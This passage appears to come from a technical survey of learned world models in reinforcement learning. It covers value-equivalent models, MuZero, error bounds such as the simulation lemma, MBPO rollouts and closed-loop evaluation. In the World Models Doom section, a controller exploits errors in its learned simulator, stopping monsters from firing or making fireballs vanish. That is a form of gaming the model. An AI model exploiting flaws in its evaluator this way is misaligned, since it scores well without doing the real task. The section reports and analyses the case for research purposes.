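Their main theorem states that if $\Pi$ contains every policy, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. This is because every policy has the same value in both, so the policies rank in the same order. $\Pi$ only needs to contain all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Leaving out even one of these can break the guarantee, because the missing policy might be the only optimal one and the model might undervalue it.

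The theorem allows very strange models. For a version of the four rooms, Grimm and colleagues picked a proper value-equivalent model at random and followed an agent through it. The agent often moved diagonally, which is impossible in the real rooms, yet every policy had its correct value.

### When the task changes

The theorem holds for one fixed set of rewards. Suppose that action $a$ really leads to state $x$ or state $y$, each with probability 1/2, but the model predicts that it leads for certain to a third state, $m$. Another action, $b$, is worth 4. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore discounting and any immediate reward for $a$. The values of the three states are $x = 10$, $y = 0$ and $m = 5$, so the real value of $a$ is

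$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 5.$$

The model also gives 5, the value of $m$. The agent prefers $a$ to $b$ and is right to do so.

Now the task changes so that $y$ is worth $-10$, while $x$, $m$ and $b$ keep their values. Action $a$ is therefore worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-10) = 0$, but the model still gives 5, so the agent chooses $a$ and loses 4 on average compared with $b$. The model is correct for exactly those value functions in which $m$ is worth the average of $x$ and $y$, which is no longer the case.

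The agent's designers could not have detected the error from any record of success on the old task, because the model's value for $a$ was exactly right. Taking action $a$ once would have revealed the error, because they would have seen it lead to $x$ or $y$ rather than $m$.

False certainty of this kind is common in practice and can be justified. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that a model without randomness can be good enough for one-step decisions in a random environment. They also show that a common way of training value-predicting models favours too little randomness, even when the model could represent the true probabilities. The training loss is the squared difference between the value of one outcome drawn from the model and the value of one outcome from the environment.

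In the example with the original values, a perfectly accurate model and the environment each produce 10 or 0 at random. They differ by 10 half the time, so the average squared loss is 50. The false model always produces 5, which is 5 away from either outcome, so its average loss is 25. Training to minimise this loss would therefore replace the true model with the false one. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing several outcomes from the model, estimating the variance of their values, and subtracting it. In their experiments, models that represent chance improved performance in some environments.

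### What MuZero's model leaves out

MuZero is the best-known agent with a value-predicting model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a successor to AlphaZero, which had reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by searching through possible moves with a simulator that contained the rules. MuZero had to learn a substitute for the simulator.

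MuZero's model has three parts. The first turns the observations so far, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a hidden state, a set of numbers inside the network. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy. Before each move, MuZero uses all three to search a tree of possible futures. The predicted policy, or *policy prior*, directs the search towards promising actions, and MuZero tends to play the move that the search tried most often.

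To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and runs the model forwards for $K = 5$ steps with the actions it actually took. Leaving aside a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^{v}(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k)\Big].$$

The first term compares the predicted reward $r_t^k$ with the reward received, $u_{t+k}$. The second compares the predicted value $v_t^k$ with a target $z_{t+k}$. In board games this target is the final result, and in Atari games it combines the next few rewards with a later estimate from the search. The third compares the predicted policy $p_t^k$ with $\pi_{t+k}$, the share of the search that went to each move. No term compares the hidden state with the real state of the game or the next image on the screen, so MuZero can discard any detail that does not help it predict these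 three quantities.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent on a scale where a human tester scores 100, compared with 1,921 per cent for R2D2, the previous best agent, which had no model. At Go, it searched as effectively as an agent with a perfect simulator, even when given ten seconds per move, up from about a tenth of a second in training. Longer searches helped much less in Atari, where gains levelled off at around 100 simulated futures per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that this might be because the model was less accurate there.

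These results do not show that MuZero's model satisfies the conditions of the theorem. In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that a small MuZero loss guarantees a small error in proper value equivalence. Their proof covers only the policy that collects the training data, whereas the theorem about optimal planning requires proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies. They then stored some of MuZero's past policies and trained the model to predict the values of those policies too, which improved performance on Atari by a small but significant amount.

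### MuZero's model on unfamiliar policies

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's model evaluates other policies. The researchers trained 30 MuZero agents on the pole-balancing task, 30 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three tasks had no randomness, so they could run any sequence of actions in the real simulator, add up its discounted rewards, and compare the total with the model's prediction.

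The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were almost exact a step or two ahead, but the error grew over longer horizons. He and colleagues then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in pole balancing and of four actions in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. They also used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. The errors were large in pole balancing and spacecraft landing. This matters because an agent cannot find a better policy by planning if its model does not predict that the policy is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where they looked only five steps ahead.

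To find out how these errors affect planning, they removed the value network's estimates from the search, which made its results depend more on the model. They then compared a search guided by the policy prior with a "free" search that initially treated all actions equally. Free search worked to some extent in pole balancing, though far less well than with the real simulator, and failed completely in spacecraft landing and Breakout. Search guided by the policy prior did better than the prior alone in pole balancing and spacecraft landing, but not in Breakout.

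The policy prior saved time, but it also kept the search close to actions that the agent often took, where the model was accurate. He and colleagues confirmed in pole balancing that searches with the prior involved smaller prediction errors. MuZero's good play is therefore evidence only that its model is useful when combined with the prior. Anyone who used the model on its own to look for unusual strategies would be relying on it outside the range in which it had succeeded. He and colleagues caution that agents trained with additional losses may behave differently, and their three tasks are much simpler than Go.

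### Goals that depend on risk

A model can also fail without any change in the rewards or policies if the agent using it cares about more than the average outcome. In the original version of the example, action $a$ gives a reward of 10 or 0, and the model predicts a guaranteed 5. Suppose the agent dislikes uncertainty and subtracts a tenth of the variance from the average. The variance of $a$ is 25, so its real score is $5 - 2.5 = 2.5$, which is worse than the guaranteed 4 from $b$. In the model, $a$ has no variance and scores 5, so the agent chooses $a$, which it would have rejected if it had known the odds.

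Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, show that this weakness is general. Proper value equivalence guarantees optimal planning only for goals that depend on the average total reward alone. It gives no such guarantee for goals such as *conditional value at risk*, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. They also prove that in some environments, planning in a proper value-equivalent model makes a risk-averse agent do worse from every state.

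Their remedy is to require the model to reproduce, for every policy, the whole probability distribution of total reward. A policy that is optimal in such a model is then optimal in the environment for any measure of risk, since every measure gives the same result in both. The model may still misrepresent states, as long as it gives the correct probability of each total. However, a full distribution takes infinitely many numbers to describe, so in general an agent cannot learn it exactly. Kastner and colleagues therefore propose matching a chosen list of statistics, which restricts the guarantee to certain measures of risk. This means the designers again have to decide what the model is for before they train it. If the agent will penalise variance, for instance, the model must match the average total reward and the average of its square.

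### What agents of 2025 and 2026 predict

Some recent work still trains models on value alone. *VPFlow* (2026) applies value equivalence to agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data. It treats two predicted states as interchangeable if they have the same value for the current goal, just as the maze model could confuse two squares at the same distance. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies MuZero's approach in a much simpler mathematical setting, where one can prove that it works.

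Other designers keep MuZero's three predictions and add a fourth, the next state, so that the hidden state is not trained for value alone. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes how EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, penalises the difference between the hidden state the model predicts and the one it computes from the next real observation. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also adds a loss for predicting the next state, which it represents as a set of separate objects.

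Models in the Dreamer family, by contrast, traditionally learned by reconstructing the images the agent saw, though several recent versions drop this requirement. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) drops it to avoid computing every pixel. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) instead trains its model to predict a compressed version of the next image, and reports better results on navigation tasks that require a long memory.

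*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) compared several of these options on Crafter, a simpler video game similar to Minecraft. Agents score higher on Crafter by unlocking many different achievements, including rare ones.

| What the model learns to predict | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| A compressed version of the next image (Dreamer-CDP) | 16.2% |
| The pixels of the image (DreamerV3) | 14.5% |
| Actions and values, following MuZero (MuDreamer) | 7.3% |
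| Neither images nor their compressed versions (Dreamer-CDP without its new loss) | 3.2% |

The difference between the top two scores is small enough to be due to chance, and DreamerV3 collected somewhat more total reward. MuDreamer's low score is more informative, but it does not count against value prediction on every task. Hauri and Zenke attribute it to Crafter's actions, which reveal relatively little about the state. MuDreamer had done about as well as Dreamer on two other sets of tasks, and it did better when the experimenters put natural scenery in the background. A model that reconstructs pixels wastes capacity on such irrelevant detail.

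Predicting observations also helps when the data lack rewards. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent built to play Minecraft that first learns to predict video. Most of this video can come without any record of the player's actions, let alone rewards, so a model trained only on value could not learn from it. Outputs for the policy, rewards and values are added later, and information about the current task is kept from influencing the model's predictions of the world. Dreamer 4 then practises inside its own model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

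Because the predictions do not depend on the task, several tasks can share one model. In the worked example, a model that had learned to predict what the agent sees after action $a$ would have represented both $x$ and $y$, so the agent would only have had to learn the new value of $y$. That advantage disappears if the model does not distinguish the two states. This can happen because a small object on the screen adds little to an error measured in pixels, even when the agent's success depends on that object.

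## How errors in a model become bad decisions

Any learned model will make some wrong predictions, and the designers of a planning agent need to know how much harm those errors can do. Small errors at each step can add up over a long plan. Searching for the best plan can make the problem worse, because the search tends to pick plans whose value the model overestimates.

### How small errors add up

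The *simulation lemma* limits how far small errors can distort a policy's value. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved it in 2002, and Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, state it for rewards between 0 and a maximum $R_{\max}$. If $v_\pi(s)$ is the true value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$ and $\tilde v_\pi(s)$ is its value in the model, then

$$\left|v_\pi(s)-\tilde v_\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_p R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

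Here $\varepsilon_r$ is the model's largest error in predicting a reward, and $\varepsilon_p$ is its largest error in predicting the next state, measured in *L1 distance*. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each possible next state. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a 50 per cent chance of getting stuck on a rug, but its model predicts 50.05 per cent. The probabilities of getting stuck and of getting across are each wrong by 0.0005, so the L1 distance is 0.001.

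The first term of the bound is the discounted sum of a reward error of $\varepsilon_r$ at every step. The second is larger because a wrong next state can affect every later reward. An L1 distance of $\varepsilon_p$ means that the model puts a share $\varepsilon_p/2$ of the probability on the wrong states. For this share, the agent at worst loses all the reward it could still have earned, which is $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ discounted by one step. The error can recur at every step, which adds another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

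The table shows the bound as a percentage of the largest possible value, for $R_{\max}=1$, perfectly predicted rewards and $\varepsilon_p=0.001$. The last column gives a tighter bound from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024).

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45% | 0.45% |
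| 0.99 | 100 | 4.95% | 4.72% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 49.95% | 33.3% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | about 500% | 83.3% |

The model is equally accurate in every row. Only the weight that the agent gives to the distant future changes, and it turns a negligible error into one that could make the model useless. In the last row, the original lemma allows an error five times as large as the largest possible value, which tells the designers nothing. Lobel and Parr trace this to an assumption in the usual proof, that the model can misplace a fresh share of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They instead track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. At least $(1-\varepsilon_p/2)^t$ of the probability remains in the right place after $t$ steps, which in this example is 95 per cent after 100 steps and 61 per cent after 1,000. For $R_{\max}=1$, this leads to

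$$\left|v_\pi(s)-\tilde v_\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_p/2)}.$$

No smaller bound is possible, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it. In the real environment, an agent in a good state receives a reward of 1 at every step, forever. In the model, it receives $1-\varepsilon_r$ and has a small chance, $\varepsilon_p/2$, of moving at each step into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. The model is almost right about each step but greatly underestimates how long the rewards will last.

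These bounds limit the error in the value of a single policy. An agent that picks the best policy in its model can lose up to twice that error, because the model may undervalue the policy that is really best and overvalue the one the agent picks. At $\gamma=0.99$, the lemma therefore allows a loss of up to 9.9 per cent of the largest possible value.

Designers can rarely use the lemma as a guarantee, since $\varepsilon_p$ is the largest error over every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. Luo and colleagues also give a version that uses the model's average error on its training data, $\varepsilon_m$. It needs a second quantity, $\varepsilon_\pi$, for the difference between the policy under evaluation and the one that collected the data. Both are KL divergences, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the rewards are right, the error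 is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_m}+\frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}.$$

The second term remains even if the model is perfect on its training data. Suppose the data came from a policy that chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy chooses one of them 50.7 per cent of the time. Then $\varepsilon_\pi$ is about 0.0001, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the second term is 28 per cent of the largest possible value. Real errors are usually far smaller than this, but the formula shows why a model that is accurate on held-out data may still evaluate a new policy badly.

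An agent can avoid some of this accumulation by not simulating. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers an agent that simulates several candidate plans for $H$ steps each, gives each outcome a score between 0 and 1, and picks the plan with the highest score. If the simulator misplaces at most a share $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ of the probability at each step and the scoring adds an error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$, each plan's estimated score is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}+\min(1, H\varepsilon_{\text{sim}})$. The agent is certain to pick the best plan if that plan's true score is higher than the next best by more than twice this amount. The error bound for a model that predicts each plan's score directly has no factor of $H$. With ten steps, an error of 0.02 per step and perfect scoring, the simulator's bound is 0.2, so a direct predictor that is never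 wrong by more than 0.15 has the better guarantee. Unlike the simulator, however, the direct predictor has to learn again if the scoring changes.

### When the search finds the errors

A worst-case bound does not tell designers which errors an agent will run into. An exact formula in Jamieson's lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning is more informative. Let $q_\pi$ be the value of taking a given action first and following $\pi$ afterwards, and let $P$ and $\tilde P$ be the real and predicted transition probabilities. If the model's rewards are right, then

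$$q_\pi-\tilde q_\pi=\gamma\,(I-\gamma\tilde P_\pi)^{-1}(P-\tilde P)\,v_\pi.$$

For each state and action, the product $(P-\tilde P)v_\pi$ is the difference between the real and predicted average value of the next state. The inverse matrix adds up these differences, with discounting, along the paths that the policy takes *in the model*. An error that leaves the average value unchanged therefore adds nothing to the sum, which is the idea behind value equivalence. If the model predicts too high an average value for some state and action, every policy that leads there looks better than it is.

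An agent that compares many plans will tend to choose one that its model overrates, even if the model is right on average. Suppose it compares 100 plans, each worth 5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average. If the agent compares 10,000 such plans, the highest estimate will average nearly 8.9, but the plan it chooses will still be worth 5.

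In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a version of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved at an average of 750. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model.

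In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that, in some episodes, stopped the model's monsters from ever firing. It could also move in a way that made a forming fireball disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads to states far from the training distribution, where the model is wrong. They had also made exploiting the model's errors easier by letting the controller read the model's hidden state, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

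To fix this, they made the model less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how random each prediction is. At 1, the model samples from the probabilities it has learned, and at higher settings unlikely outcomes become more common. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each for 100 episodes in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
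|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. But they may not have exploited the model as the early controller did. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to dodge and no need to exploit the model. More randomness helped up to a point, but at 1.30 the simulated game was so hard that the controller learned less. Scores at 1.00 and 1.15 varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations above 500, so the evidence for a best temperature is weaker than the evidence that low temperatures fail.

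### Remedies and what they cost

If errors accumulate with each simulated step, an obvious remedy is to simulate fewer steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an agent called MBPO that does this. It picks a state from its real experience, uses the model to simulate a few steps of its current policy from there, and trains the policy on many such short *rollouts*. The model therefore never has to predict an entire task, which may last 1,000 steps.

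To see how long a rollout should be, they derived a lower bound on the policy's real performance. After some terms are combined, the amount by which real performance may fall short of the estimate is at most

$$2R_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $k$ is the number of simulated steps. In this formula, $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's error on the states that the new policy visits. (Both use half the L1 distance instead of the KL divergence.) The first term falls as $k$ grows, because longer rollouts depend less on the old policy, while the second rises as the model's errors accumulate. It follows that one more step improves the bound as long as $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi$ is greater than $\varepsilon_m$. With $\gamma=0.99$,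 $\varepsilon_\pi=0.1$ and $\varepsilon_m=0.09$, the best length is 11 steps. If $\varepsilon_m$ is 0.1 or more, the agent should not use the model at all.

Designers know the model's error on old data, but not on the states that a new policy will visit. When Janner and colleagues assumed the worst about the error on those states, the best rollout length was always zero. So they measured how quickly the error grew as the policy changed, and found that more training data both reduced the error and slowed its growth. These measurements justified short rollouts empirically, without a proof.

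On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC, a leading method without a model, did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. The researchers also checked whether the hopping policy was exploiting the model by comparing its total reward in the model and in the real environment. The two totals were highly correlated, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real total, whereas an exploited model would overestimate it.

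Training on model rollouts saves real experience but requires more computation. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) reports 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as SAC, plus a large number of rollouts. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), once designers trust the model enough, the training data often contains 5 to 20 times as many simulated steps as real ones, though the real steps are still needed to correct the model's bias. Short rollouts also limit what the agent can learn from the model. If a rollout lasts five steps, anything that happens later affects the policy only through value estimates, which may also be wrong.

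A fixed rollout length is also a compromise, since a model may be reliable for 50 steps in one part of the environment and for none in another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO to estimate where the model is reliable and adapt the rollouts accordingly. Another option is to train a model to predict several steps at once, so that it never uses its own predictions as input. Luo and colleagues point out that predicting several steps ahead is harder, so each prediction may have a larger error.

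MBPO also uses an *ensemble*, a group of models that start from different random weights or train on different samples of the data. It picks one at random to predict each simulated step, so a trick that works in only one model will usually fail, just as the Doom controller's tricks failed at higher temperatures. This requires training and storing several models, and it doesn't protect against every error. Models trained on the same experience can all make the same mistake about a state missing from that experience.

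Disagreement within an ensemble can also serve as a warning. The designers subtract a penalty from the predicted reward, so that the agent plans with

$$\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty, for example by how much the ensemble's predictions differ, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose one plan has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, and another has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With $\lambda=1$ they score 6 and 7.5, so the agent takes the safer plan. If the first plan really was worth 10, caution has cost the agent 2. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, consider some allowance for uncertainty indispensable when agents learn inside a model, and cite a planner that penalises states outside the training distribution.

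A penalty also stops the agent from collecting the data that would correct the model. R-MAX, an older method that Luo and colleagues describe, does the opposite by assigning the highest possible reward to any action the agent has not yet tried a set number of times in a given state. The agent therefore seeks out what it does not know and replaces the model's guesses with data. This makes sense in a video game, where a mistake ruins only one episode, but not for a robot that might fall down the stairs.

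### Better predictions without better decisions

All these remedies try to limit the effect of prediction errors, but reducing the errors themselves does not always help. Models are usually trained to predict the recorded data accurately, whereas their designers want good decisions, and improving one may not improve the other. Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem *objective mismatch* in 2020.

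Suppose a delivery robot takes 99 steps along corridors for every step it takes near a staircase. Model A predicts 95 per cent of the corridor steps correctly, is off by a few harmless centimetres on the rest, and always predicts a fall if the robot drives over the edge. Model B predicts every corridor step correctly but never predicts a fall. Model A is therefore right about 95 per cent of the time and Model B 99 per cent. Developers who compared these scores would choose B, and their robot would fall down the stairs.

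In the Doom experiment, at a temperature of 1, the model used the probabilities it had learned from the game, and at 1.15 it distorted them. Yet the controller trained at 1.15 scored higher in the real game than the one trained at 1. The model also often got the number of monsters wrong, but the controller still learned to dodge.

MBPO's results also suggest a mismatch between a model's accuracy and its usefulness for training a policy. On the hopping robot, Janner and colleagues judged their model accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, yet training on such rollouts gave a worse policy than training on shorter ones. This evidence is weaker, since changing the rollout length also changes which states the policy trains on. Training a model to predict value rather than future states, as MuZero does, brings the model's training goal closer to the goal of making good decisions, but ties the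 model to one set of rewards.

### Learned simulators for robots and agents

The same gap has become important for robots, because many of their newer world models are video generators. These models take the current camera image and a series of actions, sometimes with a written instruction, and generate a video of what should happen next. Chen and Zhu warn against judging these videos by how realistic they look. They distinguish errors of appearance, such as a blurred texture, from errors of dynamics, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. A planner can usually work despite the blur, but it can't use a model that gets the order of events wrong to predict which action will break the glass.

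For a robot, the most important property of a model that predicts video is often *controllability*, which means that the video shows the consequences of the actions the robot specified. If the robot specifies moving its arm left and the model produces a beautiful video of the arm moving right, the video can lead the robot to choose the wrong action. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that predictive quality matters in robotics only as far as it helps the robot act. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a model's value by the decisions it makes possible. It adds that computer vision researchers may judge a model by its images and reinforcement learning researchers by task performance, so two papers can both report strong progress even though their results aren't comparable.

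Evaluators can measure a model's usefulness directly with a *closed-loop* test, in which an agent uses the model to choose its actions, these actions change what it encounters next, and the evaluators count how often it completes the task. In an open-loop test, they compare the model's predictions with a recording. World-in-World, a benchmark published in 2025, ran closed-loop tests on video models and found that controllability mattered more for success than visual quality.

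Developers also want to use learned simulators in place of real trials. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) proposes that agents do most of their training and testing in a learned simulator wherever real actions are slow, expensive or dangerous. Occasional real trials would check the results and improve both the agent and the simulator. When a simulator is used to choose between robot controllers, its success rates can be wrong as long as they rank the controllers correctly, just as a route planner can overestimate every journey time by a fifth and still pick the fastest route.

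That ranking can fail once developers optimise controllers to score well in the simulator. If the simulator sometimes lets a gripper pass through the handle of a cup, further training in it may raise a weak controller's simulated success rate from 20 to 70 per cent without improving its real performance. A close match between simulated and real rankings for controllers trained elsewhere is therefore not enough reason to trust the ranking of controllers trained in the simulator. Yang's occasional real trials would have to include some controllers trained in the simulator.

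Even an accurate simulator does not help an agent that uses it badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that process both images and text the option of simulating an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it. The models came from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families and attempted four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake on a grid, navigating a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

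Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six of the nine models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. One stayed the same, GPT-5-mini gained 2 points and GPT-5 gained 1. Despite its small average gain, GPT-5 improved from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake and from 6 to 14 per cent in Sokoban. It used the simulator in only 21 per cent of cases. Llama-4-Maverick used it in over 99 per cent and had the largest fall, from 35 to 27 per cent. When Qian and colleagues instructed the models to simulate before every action, the average success rate fell on all four tasks.

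They also tested the models on four sets of questions about images, this time with a video generator as the simulator. No model's average accuracy changed by more than a percentage point. This is weak evidence about the generator, because most of the models hardly ever used it, and GPT-5 never did.

The researchers used GPT-4o to help sort the failures by cause. In the four interactive tasks, agents often repeated the same actions or kept replanning without making progress. In the image questions, they often sent the generator a vague request and then misread the ambiguous result. An agent that had already settled on a wrong answer could ask for a simulation of that answer and take the plausible video as confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest having agents simulate several competing possibilities and compare them. The classification is less reliable than the success rates because it depends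 partly on another model's judgement. Agents more recent than GPT-5 may also use a simulator better.

If the researchers had used a learned simulator in the interactive tasks and reported only the success rates, readers might have blamed the simulator's predictions for any failures. A closed-loop score measures the model, the agent and their interaction together, so a low score does not show which of them caused the problem. A high score is just as hard to interpret, because the agent may have ignored the model or observed the real environment so often that the model's errors never had time to accumulate.

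Evaluators can tell these explanations apart by changing one part at a time. If they replace the learned model with an exact simulator and the agent still fails, better predictions alone will not help it. If they scramble the model's predictions and the agent does as well as before, its success did not depend on what the model predicted.

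## What broad competence implies about an agent's internal model

An agent can do well at a fixed set of tasks with a model that is wrong about almost everything else. It is less likely to do well at very many tasks with such a model, because a false model that leads to the right decision in one task will often lead to a wrong one in another. Researchers at Google DeepMind have turned this intuition into two theorems.

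People often cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that the theorem proves only that some optimal controller chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state. A controller that always takes the same action can satisfy this condition.

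### Agents that cope with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt prove a theorem about *causal models*, which describe how variables influence one another and therefore predict what happens when someone changes one of them. If an agent makes the best possible decision after each of a large set of changes to its environment, someone who sees only these decisions can reconstruct the correct causal model of everything that affects the agent's success.

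The proof looks for the points at which the agent's decision switches. Imagine an agent that flags machines as faulty without being able to see inside them. It gains a point for flagging a faulty machine and loses one for flagging a sound one, so it should flag a machine whenever the chance of a fault exceeds a half. An observer tells the agent that somebody has sabotaged a randomly chosen share $m$ of the machines, and raises $m$ until the agent starts flagging. If that happens at $m = 0.375$, the normal fault rate $p$ satisfies

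$$m + (1-m)\,p = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which gives $p = 0.2$. The observer then says that somebody has also made every machine damp. If the agent now starts flagging at $m = 1/6$, the fault rate among damp machines must be 0.4. The observer has learned that damp causes faults, and how strongly, without opening a machine.

Real agents rarely make the best possible decision every time. Their *regret* is the expected score they lose compared with the best policy. Richens and Everitt show that an observer can still recover an approximate causal model from such an agent, though the model may miss weak causal links. When regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find low-regret policies after changes to its environment.

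The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent makes a single decision, which must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. For example, flagging a machine as faulty meets this condition because it does not make the machine faulty. The best decision must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent needs no knowledge of it. The agent must do well after every *local intervention*, a change that sets or shifts one variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such changes. It must also know which change has occurred, like a doctor who moves to a new ward and learns that all the patients there have received a certain drug. Finally, the observer must know how the agent earns its score.

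Even then, there are exceptions, though they require finely tuned probabilities. For example, a variable that changes the spread of results but not their average doesn't affect the decisions of an agent that maximises the average, so it can't be inferred from them.

The single-decision assumption excludes most planning agents, whose actions change the situations they face next. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such agents. The second theorem covers them directly, but it requires them to pursue new goals in an unchanged environment.

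### Agents that pursue many goals

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues argue that an agent must learn how its environment works to achieve a wide range of goals.

A goal in the theorem is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta = 0.1$, it must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time at a goal that a perfect agent would achieve 80 per cent of the time. The environment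 has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and it chooses its actions without randomness.

Suppose a robot at the foot of a ramp reaches the top with probability $p = 0.3$ when it drives forward, and otherwise rolls back. An observer who doesn't know $p$ can recover it from the robot's choices:

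1. The observer picks a number of attempts $N$, say 100, and a threshold $k$.
2. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can drive forward as its first action and then reach the top in *at most* $k$ of 100 attempts, or turn left as its first action and then reach the top in *more than* $k$ of 100 attempts. It returns to the foot of the ramp after each attempt.
3. The observer records only the first action, which reveals the alternative the robot has chosen.
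4. The observer repeats this for $k = 0, 1, 2$ and so on, and notes the value $k^*$ at which the robot switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$".
5. The estimate of $p$ is $\hat p = k^*/N$.

The same steps then give the probability of every other outcome of every action in every state.

The procedure works because the robot can't influence the count once it has chosen. Each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, so a perfect robot simply picks the alternative that is more likely to come true. It switches at the median number of successes, which is never more than one away from $Np$. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but not by much, since choosing a far less likely alternative would break the limit on its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that

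$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

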